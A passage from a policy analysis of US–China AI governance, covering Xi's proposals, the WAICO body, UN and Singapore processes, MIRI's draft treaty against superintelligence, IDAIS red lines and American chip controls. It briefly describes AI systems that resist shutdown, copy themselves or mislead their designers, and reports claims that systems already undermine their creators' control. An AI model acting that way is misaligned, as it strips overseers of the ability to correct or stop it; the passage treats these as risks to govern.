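In the same passage on risk, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He named nobody, but the phrase fits Beijing's complaints about American export controls. A country that signed up to China's version of global governance could therefore end up taking a side in the dispute over chips.

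The new commitments in the speech were all about development. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars. It will set up centres for applying AI with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system. Xi promised nothing comparable for testing or securing frontier models.

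Xi spoke about AI again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. His message to the leaders of the region's smaller economies was mostly about growth. Xi (2026), in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, called the digital economy and AI "engines of innovation-driven growth" and encouraged governments to apply AI widely and let data move securely across borders. On the same day, he raised the risks of AI with Trump, the leader of the other AI power, telling him that it must remain under human control.

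### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI body at WAIC in 2025, and it was founded a year later as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters list with 12 Asian and 10 African countries among the members. The others include three Latin American states (Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela), Russia, Belarus and Serbia.

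Eight more countries, among them Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November there were 38 founding members. The United States is not one of them, and China appears to be the only member with companies close to the AI frontier.

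The agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO is therefore outside the UN, even though Beijing wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. The official summary gives broad aims, such as keeping AI "beneficial, safe and fair". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, says more specifically that WAICO would harmonise technical standards, help AI systems work together and support open source. Neither account mentions a power to inspect a laboratory, stop a release or bind members by a vote.

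WAICO was still getting started in November. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was the first member to ratify the agreement, the business news outlet Yicai reported. Guo said Beijing was working to get the organisation running and would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries. That makes WAICO look more like a development agency with an interest in standards than a regulator.

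Governments have shown more interest in WAICO than commitment to it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted representatives of about 80 countries and international organisations at the high-level meeting held during WAIC, but many of them left without signing. Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi had proposed in 2023. His presence suggests that the UN leadership does not treat WAICO as a rival, though he had good reason to be polite to his hosts.

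### Why Chinese scholars want more countries involved

*Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao 2026), by Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan University, gives the fullest scholarly argument for this approach. In the Fudan team's account, a few countries and companies hold most of the computing power, data and models and set the standards, while other countries supply data, buy products and adopt rules written elsewhere. The team fears that this "intelligence divide" will become entrenched if the same few countries write the rules for AI, and that rivalry between the great powers will add to the problem by splitting standards and making it harder to work with both sides.

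The Fudan team proposes helping countries build their own capacity, including computing infrastructure, trained staff, models for less common languages and tools for safety evaluation. This proposal is the best defence of China's emphasis on development, because a ministry without engineers cannot test a model or recognise an incident, whatever treaty its government has signed. Safeguards may also be weaker in languages that developers seldom test. Short training courses would do little about either problem, and the team warns against offering only those.

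Yao and colleagues also complain that Western governments have moved away from safety. They point out that the AI summits in Paris in 2025 and India in 2026 concentrated on innovation and investment, and that Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes. They have a point, but their own survey finds that national policies generally have shifted from security towards development, and a forum that gives every government a voice will tend to do the same.

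Cai Cuihong makes a similar argument about the bilateral talks, objecting to frameworks that Washington defined alone. Smaller states could raise the same objection to an organisation that China designed and hosts.

### Two blueprints from the World Internet Conference

An expert committee of the state-organised World Internet Conference produced two longer designs for global governance, which appeared on a research repository in November 2026. The older one is the report mentioned earlier that warned of threats to human survival. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led it with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The contributors included Tencent, Alibaba Cloud, CAICT and academics from Britain, Germany, Russia and Brazil. But the writing group consisted of Zeng's institutes, a Chinese university and conference staff, so the report is best described as written by Chinese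 institutions with foreign advice.

World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) starts from the weakness of existing promises. Nobody checks whether governments keep them, and a government that walks away pays little for it. The writers want a platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly that could set standards and oversee how governments apply them. International conventions would gradually turn voluntary commitments into obligations. The writers borrow most of the parts from other fields:

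| Existing model | What it does now | What the writers would take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Assesses climate science for governments | Regular scientific assessments linked to policy |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Has countries review each other's reports | Peer review |
| International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale | Grades accidents by severity | A common way to classify risks |
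| International Health Regulations | Oblige governments to report dangerous outbreaks | Fast notification and joint emergency response |

If an AI agent began copying itself across several countries, for instance, the first government to notice would grade the incident on the common scale and notify the platform. Other governments could then follow a protocol agreed in advance. The proposed emergency steps include suspending risky experiments, halting a model's deployment and freezing financial flows.

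The models also have weaknesses that global AI rules could share. The health regulations require a government to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency, but the WHO cannot punish a government that delays that judgement. The climate panel takes several years to complete a full assessment, which is too slow for AI.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also led, is more modest. It proposes joint work on safety evaluations, verification, incident reporting, arrangements for agents and open models, and capacity-building. It treats crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing risks, and catastrophic risks as important but poorly understood. According to an explanatory note, the text does not represent the position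 of any institution or country, so neither China nor the conference's foreign contributors have endorsed it as policy.

The second report's most useful evidence is a survey of how well 24 countries have prepared for frontier AI risks. Most have suitable institutions, but fewer than 30% (at most seven) have stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A global reporting system could collect little from the rest. This supports the argument for capacity-building if the money goes to things like incident reporting.

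### What Singapore, the scientists and the UN offer

Singapore has brought the two sides together without asking either to join an organisation. In April 2025 and May 2026, its government hosted scientific meetings on AI safety, and each produced a text called the Singapore Consensus. The steering committee for the 2026 text included Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, alongside Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. Researchers from Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI led the writing, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed.

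The result is a list of research priorities, with no commitments from governments. The 2025 text grouped them into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The 2026 version added a fourth, societal resilience, because growing misuse had shown that developers could not prevent every harm.

Companies and countries compete over AI, so the writers looked for "areas of mutual interest", where sharing research helps everyone and gives away little competitive advantage. They think most research on managing risks qualifies, as long as it does not touch sensitive intellectual property. Their clearest example is the misuse of open-weight models. They also call for shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents, shared filters that remove weapons-related material from training data, and worldwide screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

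The list is close to what Xiao and Sheehan want the two governments to discuss. It carries more weight than either of their proposals because people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and Shanghai AI Lab contributed to the text. CAICT and the British, Japanese and South Korean AI institutes also took part, but apparently no American government agency did. Concordia AI helped write the text and tracks Chinese opinion, so its newsletter is not independent evidence of how much the two sides agree.

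The International AI Safety Report has closer ties to governments. It grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, which both China and the United States attended. About 100 experts, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarise the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work, but make no policy recommendations. A panel nominated by some 30 governments, the UN, the European Union and the OECD advises them. China and the United States both took part in the first full edition, in January 2025, and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao was among its senior advisers. China also backed the second edition, in February 2026, but the United States did not.

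On 26 August 2025, General Assembly resolution 79/325 set the terms for the UN's own scientific panel and for the dialogue. The panel consists of 40 experts, no more than two from any country, who write a yearly assessment without telling governments what to do. The dialogue is a yearly meeting for exchanging views. The first was held in Geneva in July 2026, where Yao reports that participants discussed the panel's preliminary findings. Neither body can make rules, and neither covers military AI.

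| Route | What it produces | Taking part from China | Taking part from the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Training, shared standards and support for open source | The government, as founder and host | Nobody among the founding members |
| World Internet Conference reports | Proposals for global rules | The writers, CAICT and companies such as Alibaba Cloud | The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, but no AI company |
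| Singapore Consensus | Research priorities | Companies, universities, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT | Companies and universities |
| International AI Safety Report | A summary of evidence | Scientists, with government support for both editions | Scientists, with government support for the first edition only |
| UN panel | A yearly assessment | Two members | Two members, over their government's objection |

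### Slowness, American opposition and Chinese influence

Critics say that universal forums move too slowly for AI. The General Assembly decided in September 2024 to create the UN panel, and the first dialogue took place 22 months later. Concordia AI's tests showed that models' hacking ability can rise steeply in about half that time. A treaty would take even longer because governments would have to ratify it.

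Supporters can fairly reply that the bilateral route has been no quicker, since American and Chinese officials went 28 months without a formal session on AI. The scientists have been faster than either route, producing two Singapore texts in about a year, but only because no government had to accept an obligation.

American opposition is harder to overcome. In September 2025, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to bring AI under central control. When the General Assembly voted on the members of the scientific panel in February 2026, 117 countries, including China, voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. American companies make many of the most capable models, so a UN rule that the US government ignored would fail to constrain many of the models it was meant to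 govern.

The United States has not always stayed out of these efforts. In 2024, under Biden, it sponsored one General Assembly resolution on AI and China sponsored another, and both passed by consensus. American companies and scientists have kept contributing to the Singapore texts under Trump. This is evidence that Americans will help write a shared list of problems. But none of these texts is binding, so they are only weak evidence that any American government would let a UN body check its companies.

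Other critics suspect that China's proposals do more for its own standing than for safety. In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China called WAICO a "deliberate counterweight" to Western-led bodies and a way of moving developing countries onto Chinese technology. The suspicion is reasonable, given the Fudan team's account of a Malaysian company that runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's models. The team presents this as national autonomy, but Malaysia would depend on Chinese suppliers for replacements and updates.

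Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, accepts that Beijing would put its political preferences first. She does not expect, for example, that China's support for cultural diversity would extend to Taiwan's effort to build its own language model. But she thinks China's offers to keep developing countries from being shut out of the AI economy probably carry more weight with governments that have no frontier laboratories of their own. In her view, Xi was not addressing the policymakers in Washington who may dismiss his language about diversity.

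Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in the same forum that as Chinese models approach the frontier, Beijing has more reason to show foreign customers that it takes their safety concerns seriously. If WAICO trained regulators to test models, including Chinese ones, and published the results, that would be useful whatever China's motive. WAICO has announced nothing that ambitious so far, so the sceptics have the stronger argument about it for now. Their objection is much weaker for the Singapore meetings, the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel, because Beijing controls none of them.

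Large membership also creates a practical problem. Testers could not safely tell 193 governments exactly how a model helps someone make a pathogen, and few generals would describe their command systems to that many governments. The World Internet Conference's first report proposes handling the most sensitive risks in talks between senior officials, but this does little to reduce the number of governments involved. A universal forum is better suited to things that remain just as useful when everyone knows them, such as a common scale for incidents, a list of contact points and methods for testing a model that anyone can already download.

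## The case for binding limits on the most dangerous AI

An incident channel helps when officials still have time to act on a warning. If an AI system could outwit its developers and resist shutdown, a call from Washington to Beijing might come too late. Some researchers therefore want the United States and China to stop anyone from building such a system until people know how to control it.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which includes a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. The treaty defines superintelligence as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

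### The argument

The case rests on six premises:

1. AI companies are trying to build systems that surpass people at every mental task, and they could succeed soon.
2. Nobody knows how to make such a system reliably do what people want.
3. If the system turned against people, they would probably have no second chance.
4. Even a 10% chance of extinction is too high.
5. No country can remove the danger by stopping alone.
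6. The United States and China could together stop almost everyone else.

Scher and colleagues conclude that the two countries should agree on limits and check that both keep them.

AI companies say they want to build systems that surpass people, and AI systems that do AI research could get them there sooner. Today's models are already hard to control. Training adjusts billions of numbers automatically, so developers cannot write in a goal directly, and they have not managed to stop their models from lying or being jailbroken. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that more capable systems will also be hard to control, since methods might improve in time. Some companies hope that AI systems will do much of the research needed to control AI. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones too dangerous to trust with it.

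The 10% figure is a matter of opinion. In a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. Nobody can check such estimates against past cases. But nuclear regulators already guard against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely than 10% and would kill far fewer people, so a reader who puts the risk from AI at 1% could still accept the conclusion.

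The same authors estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and let everyone else continue, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two countries' power to prevent that depends largely on chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes a machine needed to produce them. Washington has more influence over both companies than Beijing does, so China's main contribution would be to restrain its own AI developers and its growing chip industry.

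### Limits on training, chips and research

Scher and colleagues would limit the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve each run in writing, and developers may use only listed methods |
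| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | A ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of a pre-treaty model with more than 10²³ operations | A ban |
| Running a group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | Legal only in a declared and monitored facility |

Companies have already gone past the proposed treaty's main limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit. Under the treaty, people could keep using it and other existing models, but nobody could train a successor on the same scale.

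The chip rule follows from the training limits. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 of them would pass 10²⁴ in less than three hours. Anyone who wanted to exceed the limits quickly would need thousands of chips, and a facility that size is hard to hide because it uses so much power.

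Each country would have 120 days to find its chip clusters, register them and bring them under monitoring. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but many small clusters would have to move. Scher and colleagues admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and their timetable for registering the smallest ones runs into the second year, well past the treaty's deadline. They estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Beijing would have to declare these chips, which American export controls were meant to keep out, and would presumably want Washington to promise not to punish their owners.

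Inspectors would work inside the data centres until engineers found secure ways to monitor chips remotely. Members would also track new chips from the factory and normally refuse to sell any to countries outside the treaty.

Limits on chips would gradually lose their effect if research continued. The number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year, so a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today might take 10²⁴ in two years. The treaty would therefore ban research into better general-purpose training methods, training across scattered small clusters, and better AI chips. Work on specific uses, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, could continue.

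Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for officials to interview many of them. American and Chinese auditors could work inside former AI laboratories, and people who reported violations could claim asylum abroad. But the Chinese government would probably find it very hard to promise safe passage to a citizen who had revealed a secret project.

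### Who would decide, and what would happen to states that refuse

An Executive Council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Both would have to agree before the council acted. A technical body would set the detailed rules, but either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a threshold for up to 30 days without the council's approval. This is nearly the opposite of what supporters of UN rules want, since two countries would write the law for everyone.

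Any member could ask for an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council decides by consensus, so China could block an inspection of a Chinese site and the United States could block one of an American site. The treaty would therefore be easier to enforce against third countries than against the two countries most able to break it. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States to use their intelligence agencies as well, but a government that found evidence that way might have to act on it alone.

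The treaty explicitly allows force. If any state, signatory or not, seemed to be building superintelligence, members would first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, a member could sabotage the state's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The member would have to publish its reasons and stop once the danger had passed, and other members would agree not to retaliate.

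The paper cites the cyberattack and air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme as precedents. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An attack on a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war, so the threat of such an attack is credible mainly against weaker states.

A country could leave the agreement after giving 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement goes beyond the withdrawal terms they found in past treaties. They also note that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

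### Six stages

Neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept such a treaty. Scher and colleagues therefore describe one route by which the two countries might get there:

1. The two presidents renounce certain uses of AI, including the first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and both countries start tracking chips.
2. Officials set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and announce large training runs in advance.
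3. The two governments negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Governments use the pause to work on control, misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power.
6. Developers build superintelligence safely.

The planned AI incident channel resembles the secure channels in stage 2, but the presidents have not made the pledge on cyberattacks, and neither government has promised to announce training runs. Supporters of narrow cooperation could also back most of the early steps. They would consider them worthwhile even if nothing followed, whereas Scher and colleagues think stopping there would leave the main danger in place.

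The pause could last for decades. Before lifting it, the authors would want an alignment research field with years of success and an established consensus that its methods work. They also warn against delaying the start of the pause. Once models can do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, and the treaty mainly covers training. Models have advanced considerably since November 2025, so that warning may already apply.

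### The IDAIS red lines

Scientists from both countries have jointly called for limits short of a halt. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have produced five statements since October 2023. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell convened the first meeting, near Oxford, with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, gives the text of that meeting's statement. The signatories called for red lines but did not name any. They wanted operators to shut down any system that crossed one, along with every copy of it.

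The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, filled in the list. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- act to gain undue power or influence
- give substantial help to people designing weapons of mass destruction
- carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses
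- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

In Venice that September, the signatories added early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be nearing a red line. A developer whose model passed one would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince other scientists that the design was safe. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also urged states to work, in the longer term, towards a regime that would prevent the development of models posing global catastrophic risks, the closest the series has come to the MIRI treaty.

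The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 focused on deception. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* reports that the signatories saw evidence of AI systems already undermining their creators' efforts to control them. They asked for red lines that states could verify and an international body to coordinate the checks.

In London in April 2026, the scientists turned to cyber and biological attacks by terrorists, criminals and lone individuals. Their statement, reproduced in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), proposes no new red lines and mentions loss of control only in a warning near the end. It calls for a "legal compact" under which dangerous cyber abilities would trigger testing and delay a model's release. The scientists were therefore asking for firmer obligations on a narrower problem. They probably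 changed subject because they expected people with few resources to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year.

Some of the Chinese signatories have influence at home. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The chief executive of Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance signed in Beijing. Two CAICT staff signed in Shanghai, but their signatures did not bind the institute, which gave loss of control a "medium-low" priority four months later. Concordia AI, whose founder Brian Tse also signed, called the Shanghai text a "consensus" in its newsletter, but it was a consensus among attendees, and no government has signed any of the five statements.

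A red line forbids a particular ability or act, while the MIRI treaty would forbid training above a certain size whatever the model could do. Governments would find red lines alone easier to accept, because companies could keep building larger models and the two countries could keep competing. But red lines are harder to apply, because inspectors can count chips before training begins but can test a model's abilities only once it exists. Officials could also argue for years about what counts as "undue" power. The line on cyberattacks is already hard to apply. The London signatories wrote that some systems could carry out operations that once took specialists weeks, but they did not ask anyone to shut those systems down.

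Binding limits are closer to a halt if developers have to prove that their models are safe. The Beijing text puts that burden on them, and Russell said after the first meeting that developers who could not meet it "cannot build or deploy their systems". If no developer can yet give such a proof for the most capable models, a government that applied the rule strictly would come close to imposing a halt.

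### Why either government would sign

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese officials and scientists as evidence that Beijing is willing to coordinate. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that "reckless competition" among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. In 2023 China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

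These statements are good evidence that senior officials will discuss joint rules, but none of them proposes a ban on training larger models. Ding also wanted the rules made under the UN, not by two countries. A collection of encouraging quotations leaves out discouraging ones, and the foreign ministry's "fearmongering" remark about a slowdown came five months later. "Human control" may also mean something broader in Beijing. DigiChina's forum on Xi's speech pointed to an essay in the party's top theory journal, published a day earlier, where the term seems to include preserving human judgement and power in general.

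Washington looks no more willing. The Trump administration rejects central control of AI by international bodies, and Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up the American lead. Americans who hear Chinese scientists' worries firsthand may not be able to change this. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) finds that people who attend Track 2 dialogues and people who brief Congress on AI work in largely separate professional circles.

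The treaty's supporters reply that leaders would act if they understood the danger. Nobody can test that in advance, but a serious accident could change minds quickly. Officials would then have little time to write a treaty from scratch.

A government that believes it is ahead would be the hardest to persuade to halt. Suppose its leaders value winning the race at 100, a reliable halt at 40 and a loss-of-control disaster at −1,000. If they are sure of beating the other country and put the chance of disaster at 1%, racing is worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000, or 89, so they race. They prefer the halt once they put the chance of disaster above about 5.5%, and at 10% racing is worth −10. Suppose instead that each country has an even chance of winning and that coming second is worth −50. Racing is then worth only 25 even with no chance of disaster, so both should prefer a halt.

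The numbers are illustrative, but many other values give the same result. Leaders who are confident of winning will sign only if they take loss of control seriously, while a country that is level or behind has other reasons to sign. Americans could therefore fairly ask whether Beijing wanted a halt for safety or for time to catch up. China might also sign while it still needed foreign chips, build up its own industry and then withdraw.

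The treaty would partly address this by banning research into better chips, letting either country veto transfers of chipmaking equipment, and allowing the council to cap production. Beijing would have its own doubts about American promises, since the United States withdrew from arms-control treaties with Moscow in 2002 and 2019.

### Enforcement inside China

Even if Xi signed in good faith, Chinese officials would have to enforce the treaty on companies they want to succeed. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI that includes a 20-year moratorium, relies on national regulators being adequately independent of politicians, but Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party. In November 2020 they halted a record share sale by the financial technology company Ant Group, days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulation. Beijing can stop a powerful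 company when its leaders want to, but it would also have to enforce the treaty when they would prefer not to.

Local officials have reason to protect companies, because growth and investment help their careers. During a national campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to shield their industries, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. A province with a successful AI company might delay an inspection or leave a chip cluster off the register. The company might also deceive the officials, for example by training parts of a model in separate runs below the limit and combining them later.

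China's civil nuclear industry suggests that inspections can work without independent regulators. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects some Chinese facilities and works with two agencies that belong to party-led ministries. The precedent is limited because China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chooses which civilian facilities to offer for inspection.

The MIRI treaty would depend less on Chinese regulators than ControlAI's plan would, because American inspectors would work inside Chinese data centres and medium-sized training runs would need their approval. A provincial official could not easily let a run go ahead without proper scrutiny. But each country would enforce the ban on research mainly through its own agency, and a small team working on a better training method needs few chips and leaves little for a satellite to detect. The research ban would therefore be the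 easiest part of the treaty for a favoured company to break, in the United States as well as in China.

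## The case for keeping the lead and limiting cooperation

If the United States and China both stopped training larger models, the United States would give up its lead in AI. Many people in Washington think this lead does more for safety than any treaty could. They expect whoever has the best models to have the most say over how the world uses them, and they don't want the Chinese Communist Party to have that say. Most of them accept some talks with Beijing, but they disagree about when to talk, what to sign, and whether to discuss the chips that keep the United States ahead.

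### Why it might matter who leads

Anthropic, an American AI company, makes the fullest version of the argument in *2028*, a policy paper published on 14 May 2026, while Trump was in Beijing. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and Anthropic fears that powerful AI will remove that limit. It also expects AI to shift the military balance quickly, because a government can put a new model into use within weeks. Its example is its Mythos model, which can combine software flaws into an attack. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have used it to attack American infrastructure before American defenders had anything similar.

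Anthropic also argues that a long lead makes accidents less likely. When laboratories in two countries are level, each has a reason to release a model before it has finished testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A company that is 18 months ahead can spend six months on extra tests and still be a year ahead, whereas a company with a three-month lead would lose it. Anthropic adds that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions than American ones, so it would be more dangerous for them to be ahead.

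The paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, Washington has closed the gaps in its chip controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. When American laboratories make a big advance that year, China does not match it until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set rules and secure their software, and the United States has more leverage to get Beijing to cooperate on AI governance. In the other version, Washington has done little and Chinese models are only a few months behind. The Chinese government puts AI to use faster than its rivals do, Chinese military hackers get further into foreign infrastructure, and cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries.

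Anthropic wrote these scenarios to support a policy and left out an awkward one in which the United States is far ahead and an American company loses control of its own model. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding accuses the company of holding its beliefs about China with religious certainty. Anthropic also competes with Chinese laboratories for customers, so controls that slow them would help its business.

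The main reply to the argument is that a lead delays a dangerous Chinese model but doesn't prevent one. Singer (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that people can misuse a model developed in San Francisco or Shenzhen to cause catastrophic harm anywhere.

How much the delay helps depends on the danger. It may help a lot against cyberattacks, because defenders can use the time to repair software. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, with access to Mythos, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. A lead helps against loss of control only if the leading company spends the time on safety, but American companies also race each other. A company 18 months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival might be only weeks ahead of its nearest American one, and chip controls on China would not widen that smaller lead.

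### What the chip controls cover

People who want a longer lead mostly want tighter controls on chips, because computing power is what Chinese laboratories lack most. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

A company that wants to export an advanced AI chip must apply for a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which considers how powerful the chip is, where it is going and who will use it. The bureau has expanded these controls since October 2022, though not steadily, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The trade lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) explain the guidance the bureau issued in May 2026.

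| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The bureau begins a series of expanding controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for worldwide licensing |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce that plan |
| January 2026 | The bureau stops presuming that it will refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 chip in China, and starts judging them case by case |
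| May 2026 | The bureau confirms that exporters need a licence to supply Chinese companies' offices and subsidiaries in other countries |
| November 2026 | The bureau restricts data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies |

The H200, a powerful chip but not Nvidia's best, is the main exception to the tightening. *The Trump–Xi Summit* (Harding and Smith, 2026), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, recounts how Trump reversed American policy in December 2025 and let Nvidia sell the chip to China in return for 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into the regulations. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include enough supply for American buyers, independent testing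 in the United States, and checks on customers and potential remote users.

By mid-May, the Commerce Department had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. Few of those chips seem to have reached China. H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). AsiaOne reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC in November that orders were still scarce and the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence.

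The November rule addresses a gap in American law, which had covered the sale of chips but not their remote use by renters. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with a "significant" amount of computing power. The bureau sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it handles in each operation. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold.

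Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above that level have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Exporters also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is an American company. The rule took effect on 19 November, but the bureau is accepting comments until January and could still change it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said America's best AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

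Congress may go further. In September, Republicans agreed to attach two bipartisan bills to the annual defence bill, Roll Call reported. One would require advanced chips to carry location trackers, and the other would press allied countries to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Most of the industry, though not Anthropic, lobbied against the bills.

Critics of the controls argue that they push China to build its own chips sooner. Chinese companies supplied more than 41% of the AI accelerator chips shipped in China in 2025, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Anthropic answers that Beijing had subsidised its chip industry for years before the controls began. The 41% figure is not enough to resolve this disagreement, since Chinese companies could win a large share of a market that the controls have kept small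 and still produce far less computing power than Nvidia.

### Promises that are hard to check

Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, doubts that Beijing would keep an agreement that slowed it down. He argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Chinese government worries more about falling behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models, and sees safety talks as a way to get technology. He cites the complaints China made in Geneva in 2024 about chip controls.

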